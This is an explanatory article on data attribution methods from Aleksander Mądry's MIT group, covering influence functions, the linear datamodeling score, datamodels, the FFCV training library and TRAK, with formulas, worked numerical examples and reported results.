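# Logan Engstrom and data attribution in Aleksander Mądry's lab: datamodels, FFCV, TRAK and MAGIC

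## What data attribution asks, and what Engstrom worked on

Data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's predictions depend on its training examples. The central question is how a prediction would have changed if the model had been trained without some of those examples. A good answer helps the model's developers trace an odd output to its source, find mislabelled data or decide what to train on next. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers in Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT produced three methods for answering this question, called datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC. They also wrote FFCV, a software library for fast training that made datamodels practical to compute. Logan Engstrom, a graduate student in the group, co-wrote the papers on datamodels, FFCV and MAGIC. Other members of the group wrote the TRAK paper.

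The training set is the list of examples, say 50,000 labelled photographs, from which a learning algorithm produces a model. The model output is the single number to be explained, such as the model's loss (a measure of its error) on one test photograph, or its margin there, which is the raw score for the correct class minus the highest raw score for any other class. An attribution method gives every training example a score for its effect on that number. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a method as a function that takes a test example and a training set of *n* examples and returns *n* real numbers.

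The obvious way to get such scores is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again and comparing the results, then repeating this for every other example. The same retrained models can be used for every test photograph, but each training example needs its own retrained model. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) cut the training time of a small network on half of CIFAR-10 to 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Even at that speed, 50,000 runs would take almost ten days, and runs on the full data would take roughly twice as long. For a model that takes a day to train, 50,000 runs would take about 137 years. These runs would directly measure only the effect of deleting images one at a time, not the effect of deleting a group.

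### The influence function

The influence function, developed in robust statistics long before deep learning, estimates the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. It replaces deletion with a tiny change in the example's weight, whose effect can be computed with calculus. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

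Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to one training example $z$, and ask how fast the minimum moves as $\epsilon$ grows from zero. At a minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

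where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule then converts movement of the parameters into movement of any model output $f$:

$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } f \;=\; -\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted effect of deletion is the influence times $-1/n$. (Park and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. That version measures the effect of taking the example out, and anyone who wants to add up scores for the examples left in needs the sign back.)

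The last factor, the gradient of the training example's loss, measures how strongly that example still pulls on the parameters and in which direction. It is close to zero for an example the model already fits well and large for an outlier. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set, so one example shifts the parameters a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and hardly at all where it rises steeply. The gradient of the output picks out the part of that shift that affects the prediction.

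Koh and Liang showed that the formula needs both the training-loss factor and the inverse Hessian, by testing it on a logistic regression model (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they dropped the factor for training loss, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that had almost no effect. When they dropped the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, because pixel values are never negative, even though many of those 7s actually did harm.

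The Hessian $H$ also requires the most computation. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, which is infeasible for millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix. For each test example, they used an iterative procedure to approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the output's gradient, then took the inner product of the result with each training example's gradient.

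### From logistic regression to deep networks

The formula works well for logistic regression. With the usual penalty on large parameters, the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, $H$ has an inverse, and training reaches the same parameters from any starting point. Retraining without an example therefore gives one well-defined model, usually close to the original. Koh and Liang tested the formula on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes after actual retraining.

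Rubinstein and Hopkins report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that even here, including in logistic regression, the formula tends to underestimate the effect of removals when the model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. A model that just outputs the average of its data shows how this can happen. Fitted by squared error to 1, 2 and 6, it outputs 3. Without the 6, the average falls to 1.5, a change of −1.5, but the influence function predicts −1 because it keeps the 6's contribution to the curvature after deleting the 6 itself. With thousands of examples and one parameter, the error would be too small to notice.

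Deep networks meet none of the conditions that make logistic regression easy. Their loss surface has many minima, and in some directions it is flat or curves downward, so $H$ may have no inverse. Practitioners work around this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, which they call damping. They also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not zero and the first step of the derivation above no longer holds. Training also depends on a random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. Two runs on identical data with different seeds end at different parameters and disagree on some predictions, so a model retrained without an example differs from the original for reasons unrelated to that example.

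Koh and Liang knew about the first two problems and still got useful estimates from a small convolutional network on MNIST. But that network had only about 2,600 parameters, and they retrained it by continuing from its existing parameters instead of starting over. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the estimates stayed accurate in other settings. They began with networks trained on the Iris flower measurements, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so a crude approximation of $H^{-1}$ could not explain any errors. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth lowered it too. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, they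 found that even the leave-one-out results were noisy, so there was no reliable ground truth to compare the estimates with.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) gave a more charitable reading in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, concluding that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". They split the gap between the influence estimate and real retraining into five parts. Most of the gap came from retraining from scratch instead of from the trained parameters, from damping, and from training that had stopped short of a minimum. The errors from the linear approximation and from solving the linear system inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They showed that the formula does approximate well the effect of reducing one example's weight while penalising large movements in the parameters or in the model's existing predictions,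 which they called the proximal Bregman response function.

That defence holds for some uses, such as finding mislabelled images, where it may not matter whether the scores match a fresh training run. But it leaves the counterfactual question unanswered, because the parts of the gap that Bae and colleagues reclassify are what separate the estimate from a model trained without the data. Later work has mostly accepted their account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the proximal version as its target, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces that version as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

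### The linear datamodeling score

In *Data Attribution at Scale*, their notes for a tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML, Ilyas, Georgiev and colleagues (2024) favour testing attribution methods directly, by comparing their predictions with the results of real retraining. Looking at the top-ranked images is a bad way to choose between methods, because a training photo can resemble the test photo and have little effect on the model's output for it. Park and colleagues had turned the retraining test into a number, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is computed for one test example as follows.

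1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. This is the subsampling fraction.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, that is, the correlation between their rankings. It is 1 when the two orders agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

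The method's overall score is its average score over many test examples. The summing in step 3 is a mild assumption, because influence functions and most other attribution methods already treat the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects.

Suppose the training set has only three images, A, B and C, and the output is the margin on one test photo. A method gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and −1. With $\alpha = 2/3$, there are three possible subsets. The retrained outputs here are invented.

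| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |

The differences in rank are 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2, so Spearman's formula gives $1 - \frac{6\times 2}{3\,(3^2-1)} = 0.5$. The method's scores correctly predicted that A and B together do best, but had the wrong order for which of the two matters more. If the method had scored A at 1 and B at 2, the sums would have been 3, 0 and 1, the rankings would have agreed, and the LDS would have been 1.

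Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the LDS, so a method can have a perfect LDS and still be badly wrong about how much an output will move. If each recorded output comes from a single training run, part of its variation comes from the random seed rather than the data, and even flawless attribution scores may get an LDS below 1. The choice of $\alpha$ also matters when comparing published figures, since predicting the effect of removing half the data is a different task from predicting the effect of removing 1%.

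The test takes a lot of computation, though much less than leave-one-out. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, and researchers can reuse those models to evaluate any number of methods. Chapter *III* of the tutorial notes applies the test to Koh and Liang's estimator, on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and reports a very low LDS. It adds that a low score does not rule out other uses for the estimator.

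### Who wrote what

Engstrom came to data attribution from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to care about but enough to make a classifier fail. Engstrom studied them in a series of papers with Andrew Ilyas that began in 2017, and in a master's thesis supervised by Mądry, *Understanding the landscape of adversarial robustness* (Engstrom, 2019). An undated MIT School of Engineering profile, *Logan Engstrom*, mentions an interest in making machine learning more robust and reliable and AI "more human aligned". MIT CSAIL's page *Logan Engstrom*, last updated in December 2025, lists Engstrom as a graduate student in the university's computer science and AI laboratory.

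The datamodels paper fits a simple function to the outputs of a very large number of retrained models. Ilyas, Sung Min Park and Engstrom wrote it with Guillaume Leclerc and Mądry, and a footnote marks the first three as equal contributors. The FFCV paper lists Leclerc first, followed by Ilyas, Engstrom, Park, Hadi Salman and Mądry, according to Engstrom's author page on dblp, a computer science bibliography.

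Park, Kristian Georgiev, Ilyas, Leclerc and Mądry wrote TRAK, which estimates attribution scores from a handful of trained models. TRAK is also part of Park's doctoral work, and *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data* (Park, 2024) presents it as a way to make the datamodels approach scale. Engstrom is connected to TRAK indirectly, through the datamodels paper it builds on and through the ICML tutorial, whose notes Engstrom wrote with Ilyas, Georgiev and Park.

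*MAGIC* (2025) presents a method that computes the influence function by differentiating through the training run. Its two authors, Ilyas and Engstrom, share equal credit. Ilyas is the only person credited on all four papers.

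## Evidence from retraining: datamodels and FFCV

Datamodels compute attribution scores from retrained models, which the LDS uses to check such scores. The datamodel approach treats training as a black box, so it needs no Hessian and works whether or not training stops at a minimum of the loss.

### Fitting a datamodel

For one test image and a training set of $n$ images, the procedure runs as follows.

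1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the images.
2. Train a network from scratch on each subset.
3. Record each network's margin on the test image, $y_i$.
4. Write each subset as a list of $n$ zeros and ones, $\mathbf{1}_{S_i}$, with a one for every training image it contains.
5. Find the weights, one per training image, that best predict the margins from the lists.

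The last step solves

$$\theta = \arg\min_{w\in\mathbb{R}^n}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_i} - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This is LASSO regression, which suits the problem if each prediction depends on only a small part of the training set. The fit also includes a constant, which the formula omits. The weights are the attribution scores, and the predicted effect of removing a group of images is the sum of their weights.

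The invented results in the earlier LDS example show how this works. Without a penalty or a constant, the three subsets give three equations: $w_A+w_B=2.5$, $w_A+w_C=0.4$ and $w_B+w_C=0.9$. The solution is $w_A=1.0$, $w_B=1.5$ and $w_C=-0.6$. This datamodel predicts that removing B would lower the margin by 1.5 and removing C would raise it by 0.6.

Real datamodels for CIFAR-10 have 50,000 weights and are fitted to noisy margins, so the penalty matters a lot. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks predicted margins for new subsets less accurately than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen $\lambda$. Ilyas and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each test image, using 50,000 networks held out from the fit.

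They fitted margins because a record of right and wrong answers doesn't show how confident the network was. The networks were either all right or all wrong on more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, so a regression on correctness would have no variation to explain for those images.

Steps 1 and 2 do not involve the test image, so the same pool of networks can be used for every test image. Each trained network produces 10,000 margins, one for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and only the regression has to run separately for each image. The regressions use only the subsets and the margins, so there is no need to store the networks. The same pool also yields datamodels for the 50,000 training images, as long as each regression excludes the networks that trained on that image.

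A datamodel therefore describes a training procedure, averaged over random seeds. Koh and Liang's influence function starts from one particular trained model.

### What the subsampling fraction changes

The choice of $\alpha$ affects which relationships a datamodel can detect. For a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky, subsets that keep most of the training set will always include plenty of similar planes, so the margin will hardly vary. The datamodel then gives each of those planes almost no weight, even though the network would do badly on the photograph if it trained on none of them. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, which reveals the group's effect on the margin and allows the regression to divide that effect among its members.

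An unusual image that depends on two or three training photographs needs large subsets, in which the margin stays high unless one of those photographs is missing. In small subsets they are usually missing along with many others, so the regression can't easily isolate their effect.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation, fitting linear regressions instead of neural networks on a million random subsets. Large values of $\alpha$ worked best for predicting the effect of removing small groups, and small values worked better for large groups. They have no theory that gives the right $\alpha$ for a particular question, and in their experiments they computed datamodels at several values.

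### Four million networks

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a version of Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images labelled by land use. This version of FMoW had 21,404 training images in 62 classes.

| Fraction kept ($\alpha$) | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FMoW networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 |
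| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 |

The total is just under four million. The CIFAR-10 network reached 93% accuracy when trained on all the data. The FMoW network reached only 34%, partly because the researchers chose not to start from a pretrained model.

Training a network on half of CIFAR-10 takes 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), so one A100 can train about 5,000 networks a day and a machine with eight can train about 40,000. The eight-GPU machine would train the 300,000 half-subset networks in about seven and a half days. If training time is proportional to subset size, it would train all 3.15 million CIFAR-10 networks in a little over six weeks.

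Fitting the regressions also took a lot of computation. For $\alpha=50\%$, the lists of zeros and ones alone took up about 60 GB, and there were 60,000 datamodels to fit. Standard LASSO software ran out of memory or took too long, so the group wrote its own GPU solver.

### FFCV

Both the training runs and the regressions relied on FFCV. The 2022 datamodels paper cited the library's code. The paper describing FFCV appeared a year later at CVPR, a computer vision conference, with Engstrom as one of three equal first authors.

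Before a GPU can train on a photograph, the computer has to read the file, decode it, apply random crops and flips, and copy the result to the GPU. In *FFCV*, Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023) timed these stages for a standard ImageNet setup on a machine with eight A100s. Reading the whole dataset from memory took 75 seconds. Decoding and the other processing raised that to about 1,200 seconds, and adding training made little difference. The GPUs were mostly waiting for data, and training would have run about 30 times faster if the data had always been ready.

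FFCV speeds up each stage before the training step:

- **File format.** FFCV packs the dataset into a single file, divided into large pages, with a table that records where each example is. The computer can read big blocks instead of opening a million small files. The table also makes it easy to load an arbitrary subset, which datamodels require for every run.
- **Caching and preloading.** When the dataset fits in memory, all the training runs on a machine can share one copy. When it does not fit, FFCV fixes the random order at the start of each pass and loads examples before the network needs them.
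- **Compiled processing.** FFCV translates the cropping and flipping steps from Python into machine code. The compiled code also escapes a restriction that normally stops Python threads from running at the same time.
- **Asynchronous transfer.** The next batch of images travels to the GPU while the GPU is still training on the current one.

With FFCV, Leclerc and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to 75% accuracy on ImageNet in about 20 minutes on eight A100s, roughly half the time the best previous system took. Some of the gain came from other known tricks, such as starting with smaller images, but FFCV was still the fastest when they changed only the data loader. They also trained eight smaller networks at once, one per GPU, without slowing any of them down, which is much closer to how datamodels use the library. In a sparse regression of the kind datamodels need,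 replacing the standard loader with FFCV made the solver 1.6 times faster.

FFCV makes each training run faster but doesn't reduce the number of runs a datamodel needs. The 17-second training time is only partly due to FFCV, because the CIFAR-10 network was a small ResNet that other developers had already optimised for speed. The library helps less when GPU calculations take up most of the time, as they do with very large models and most language models.

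### How well the predictions held up

Ilyas and colleagues first tested the CIFAR-10 datamodels on new random subsets, each half the size of the training set. They trained 100 networks on each subset and averaged the margins to remove most of the variation from random seeds. Across all test images and subsets, the predicted and actual margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99.

The datamodels had learned from random subsets, so removing chosen images from the full training set is a harder test. For each of a few hundred test images, the researchers selected groups of 10 to 1,280 training images in five ways. Two used the datamodel's highest and lowest weights, and the other three used influence functions, a related gradient method called TracIn, and similarity inside a trained network. They then retrained up to 20 times without each group. The predicted and actual changes in margin had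 a Spearman correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on FMoW. Predictions became noisier for removals of up to 10,240 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, but the correlation stayed high. Removing images with zero weight had almost no effect, as the datamodels predicted.

The researchers also used these weights to estimate how many training images must be removed to flip a prediction. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the training images with the highest weights, in groups of increasing size, and retrained to find where the average margin fell below zero. Retraining confirmed only 67% of their first estimates, so they enlarged each group by 20%, which raised this to 92%. For about half the test images, removing roughly 200 chosen training images was enough. (The paper gives the number as under 200 in one place and 250 or fewer in another, but both times equates it with 0.4% of the training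 set, which is 200.) For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best rival method needed more than 600 to flip as many. Slides from a talk by Ilyas and colleagues show an image of a boat, classified with 71% confidence, that is labeled "airplane" after nine training images are removed.

These are upper limits, since a smaller group might also work. Mislabelling images has a larger effect than removing them, because a wrong label trains the network towards the wrong answer. For half of the test images, giving 35 chosen training images the label of the most likely wrong class was enough to flip the prediction.

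The researchers also used high weights to find overlap between the training and test sets. They showed crowd workers each CIFAR-10 test image beside the training images with the largest weights, and asked whether any showed the same object or scene. For about 10% of the test images, more than half the workers chose the same training image as a match. Some of these pairs are near-duplicates, so test accuracy partly measures memorization.

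### Why 0.99 is not an LDS

The correlations of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94 pool results from many test images. Some test images are easy and have high margins on every subset, while others are hard and have low ones. A method can get a high pooled correlation by distinguishing easy images from hard ones, even if it does not identify which training images matter.

Suppose an easy image has actual margins of 10, 11 and 12 on three subsets, and a method predicts 12, 11 and 10. A hard image has margins of 0, 1 and 2, and the method predicts 2, 1 and 0. Within each image the correlation is −1, the worst possible, but pooling all six points gives a correlation of about 0.95.

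The removal experiment compares changes in margin, so differences in difficulty between images matter less there. But it mixes removals of 10 images with removals of 1,280, so a method can do well partly by predicting that larger removals have larger effects.

The LDS avoids this problem because it averages per-image correlations. In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues report an average per-image Spearman correlation of 0.320 for CIFAR-10 datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks. Pooling explains only part of the gap between this figure and 0.99, because the 0.99 result also used three times as many networks and margins averaged over 100 runs. The researchers also plotted a few test images separately and saw a clear linear relationship within each. Still, 0.320 is a better guide than 0.99 to how a datamodel might compare with other attribution methods.

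### The link to empirical influence

Datamodels resemble an earlier method that estimates influence from retrained models, without derivatives. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) wanted to know how much each training image affects accuracy on each test image. Leave-one-out retraining required too much computation, so they trained networks on random 70% subsets of the data, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their estimate is how often networks trained with a given image classify the test image correctly, minus how often networks trained without it do. Every network falls into one of these two groups for every training image, so the whole pool contributes to every estimate. Feldman and Zhang also gave the MIT group the 5,000 networks it used to begin its work on datamodels.

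Lemma 1 of the datamodels paper connects the two methods. Take random half-subsets, record only whether each network is right, and fit the weights by ordinary least squares, with no penalty. Code each training image as +1 when it is in the subset and −1 when it is out. As the number of networks grows, the fitted weights satisfy

$$\left(1+\tfrac{2}{n}\right)w_{\text{OLS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{infl}} \;\to\; 0,$$

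where $w_{\text{infl}}$ is the list of influence estimates. For 50,000 images the factor $1+2/n$ is practically 1, so each weight is half the corresponding influence estimate. The reason is that in a large random subset, the presence of one image says almost nothing about the presence of another. The regression then has no overlap between images to untangle, and each weight depends only on the difference between the "in" and "out" averages. The half appears because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two.

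Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, extended the result to any subsampling fraction, for subsets that include each example independently. They also showed that, in the ideal case, LASSO shrinks every average influence towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The two methods perform very differently when the number of networks is limited. Ilyas and colleagues changed one component at a time on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the probability that a method ranks a network that classifies the test image correctly above one that misclassifies it, where guessing would score 0.5.

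| Method | Networks | Fitted to | Average correlation per image | Predicting right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 25,000 | right or wrong | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Influence estimate | 100,000 | right or wrong | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Influence estimate | 100,000 | margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| LASSO datamodel | 100,000 | margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

The switch to margins helped most. It even improved predictions of whether a network would be right, because a margin measures how close each network's output was to changing. LASSO helped because the influence estimate for an image with no real effect is still slightly off zero by chance. Added together, tens of thousands of these errors outweigh the few effects that matter, and LASSO removes most of the errors. Training more networks reduces the same errors, though quadrupling the number gave the smallest gain of the three changes.

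Feldman and Zhang's estimates are still suitable for their original purpose, which was to find individual pairs of images with a large effect. That requires far fewer networks than predicting the result of training on an arbitrary subset.

### Linearity and cost

Training a deep network is a long, highly nonlinear computation, so it is surprising that adding up one number per training image predicts the result at all. Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for this additive assumption beyond the fact that it works.

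Saunshi and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They split the output into a constant, a separate effect for each training example, and interactions among two or more examples. A linear datamodel misses exactly the interactions. They then consider pairs of overlapping training sets and ask how similar the resulting outputs are. If $\rho$ measures the overlap beyond what chance would produce, from 0 to 1, and $\bar h(\rho)$ is the average product of the two outputs divided by the average squared output, then

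$$\frac{\text{squared size of the interactions}}{\text{average squared output}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Stable outputs therefore limit how large interactions can be. Using a related method, they estimated that the ratio on the left was below 0.1 for almost half of 1,000 test images. The fit looked worst for images near the boundary between classes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the average squared output includes the constant. An image with a large average margin therefore gets a low ratio even if the linear part explains little of the variation across subsets. This could also explain some of the poor results near the boundary, where average margins are small.

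Their argument for using margins is more convincing. Suppose a network needs to train on enough similar examples to classify an image correctly. Once it has plenty, the probability of a correct answer is close to 1, and removing one example changes almost nothing, but removing many can make the probability drop sharply. Adding up the individual effects on the probability then badly underestimates the effect of removing the group. A margin has no upper limit and can keep falling steadily as examples are removed. In their simple model, a version of the margin is exactly linear, though the model assumes a particular S-shaped curve that real networks may not follow.

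Datamodels are also limited by the amount of compute they need. The same pool of networks can be used for any number of test images, but only for one training set and one training procedure. When Ilyas and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 datamodels to predict the behaviour of a different network, a ResNet-18, the predictions still worked but were less accurate. Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" for attribution, accurate but often too compute-intensive to use, and they developed TRAK as a substitute that needs less compute.

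## Evidence from approximation: how TRAK works and how it was tested

Influence functions work well for logistic regression but poorly for deep networks. TRAK therefore approximates a trained network with a logistic regression and scores the training examples in that simpler model. In most of its tests, it used between 5 and 100 trained networks, while datamodels need thousands. TRAK stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". A kernel measures how similar two examples are, and this one compares their gradients after training.

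### Turning a network into a logistic regression

TRAK explains the log-odds of the correct class, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to that class. It behaves much like the margin that datamodels predict. It also lets the usual classifier loss, $-\log p$, be written as $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a logistic regression with only two outcomes, right and wrong. TRAK therefore needs only one regression for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, instead of one for every pair of classes.

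In a logistic regression, $f$ is a linear function of the parameters, but in a network it is not. The first step of TRAK replaces $f$ with its linear approximation around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$f(z;\theta)\;\approx\; f(z;\hat\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(z;\hat\theta)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Only $\theta$ can vary on the right-hand side, so the gradient is a fixed list of numbers describing the example, like the pixel values in an ordinary logistic regression. The approximation is reasonable if training on slightly different data would change the parameters only slightly. The features a network uses change quickly early in training. TRAK does not model this stage, and Park and colleagues suggest that this may account for some of its errors.

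Each gradient has one entry per parameter, so it can contain millions of numbers. The second step shortens it by random projection. If $p_{\text{par}}$ is the number of parameters, TRAK draws a matrix $P$ with $p_{\text{par}}$ rows and $k$ columns of random numbers, and computes

$$\phi(z)=P^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(z;\hat\theta).$$

Each of the $k$ entries of $\phi(z)$ is a randomly weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. For two examples, the product of their matching entries equals, on average, the inner product of their full gradients. Summing these products over all $k$ entries reduces the relative noise. The sum is $k$ times too large, but this factor cancels in the final score. Park and colleagues used $k=20{,}000$ for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for their language models.

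For a model with 300 million parameters and $k=1{,}024$, the matrix $P$ would take up more than a terabyte. The TRAK software generates the random numbers on the GPU as it needs them, so it never stores the matrix. Random projection remains a common way to shrink gradients. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on models with about 100 million parameters, uses a version that projects the gradient of each weight matrix from both sides with two small matrices.

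### Scoring the training examples

Suppose someone removes one example from a fitted logistic regression. The parameters no longer minimise the loss on the remaining data. Newton's method looks for the new minimum by fitting a bowl-shaped curve to the loss at the current point and jumping to the bottom of the bowl. The statistician Daryl Pregibon published a formula in 1981 for the result of a single jump. In TRAK's notation, the third step estimates how much training example $i$ raises the output on test example $z$ as

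$$\frac{\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i).$$

$R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $h_i$ is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature in the direction of its gradient. The denominator corrects the influence function's error in the earlier example of averaging 1, 2 and 6. The 6 has leverage 1/3, so dividing the predicted change of −1 by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 gives the correct change, −1.5.

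Park and colleagues then dropped both $R$ and the denominator, because neither improved the LDS. This leaves the single-model formula

$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q,$$

which gives a list of $n$ scores, one per training example. Its parts are:

- $\phi(z)$, the projected gradient of the test example, a list of $k$ numbers.
- $\Phi$, a matrix with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, whose rows are the projected gradients of the training examples.
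- $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$, a $k\times k$ matrix that gives less weight to directions in which the training examples already have large gradients.
- $Q$, an $n\times n$ diagonal matrix whose entries are $1-p_i$, the probability the network gives to the wrong classes on each training example.

With $k=1$, every projected gradient is a single number. Suppose the test example's projected gradient is 2, and three training examples have projected gradients of 1, 2 and −1, with one-minus-probability terms of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Then $\Phi^{\top}\Phi=1^2+2^2+(-1)^2=6$, and the scores are as follows.

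| Training example | Projected gradient | $1-p_i$ | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 6 | 0.17 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 / 6 | 0.07 |
| C | −1 | 0.4 | 2 × (−1) × 0.4 / 6 | −0.13 |

B's gradient is the closest match to the test example's gradient, but B counts for less than A because the network already gives B's correct label a 90% probability. C lowers the output.

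Restoring $R$ would replace the 6 with 0.85 and make all three scores about seven times larger, without changing their order. TRAK scores are therefore a poor guide to how much an output will change, and the LDS does not measure the size of that change.

### The relation to influence functions

The same formula comes from the influence function with one substitution. For the loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the second derivatives for training example $i$ are

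$$p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i g_i^{\top}\;-\;(1-p_i)\,\nabla^2_\theta f(z_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $f$ on that example. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first part and drops the second, which measures how the network itself curves. If the influence function uses this matrix instead of the Hessian, and projected gradients instead of full ones, it gives TRAK's single-model score, apart from a constant factor and the omitted $R$.

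Without the second part, the matrix has no directions that curve downward. It can still have flat directions, and it must have them when a network has more parameters than training examples. Random projection deals with this too, because a $k\times k$ matrix built from more than $k$ examples usually has an inverse. TRAK can therefore omit the damping that influence functions need in deep networks.

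### Averaging and setting small scores to zero

The fourth step computes scores from several networks, each trained on a different random half of the data, and averages them. Averaging reduces the effect of the random seed. The random halves help with near-duplicates, as they do for datamodels, because some networks train without one of the copies. Park and colleagues average the $Q$ matrices separately from the rest of the formula and multiply the two averages. On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, this raised the LDS from 0.416 to 0.499.

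The last step moves each score toward zero by a threshold $\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, the scores in the example become about 0.07, 0 and −0.03. LASSO has much the same effect on datamodel weights. The step helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two-class tasks, perhaps because each prediction in those tasks depends on a larger share of the training set.

### How well TRAK predicted retraining

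Park and colleagues measured the LDS on 100 random halves of each training set. They trained five models on each half and averaged their outputs to reduce noise, then repeated the comparison for 2,000 test examples. The tasks included CIFAR-10, ImageNet and QNLI, in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. For QNLI they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model. The table compares TRAK with datamodels fitted to far more models.

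| Task | Method | Models trained | Minutes on one A100 | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| QNLI | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK did slightly better than datamodels in each case, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Datamodels can do better than TRAK when they are fitted using many more networks.

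With 100 models, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 was about 0.36 in one experiment and 0.41 in another, which is far from perfect. Ilyas and colleagues reported 0.320 for datamodels, but they tested a different model output, so the scores can't be used to rank the two methods. TRAK and datamodels also disagree a good deal about individual images. Among training images with nonzero datamodel weights, the rank correlation with those weights was 0.26 for TRAK scores and 0.03 for influence functions.

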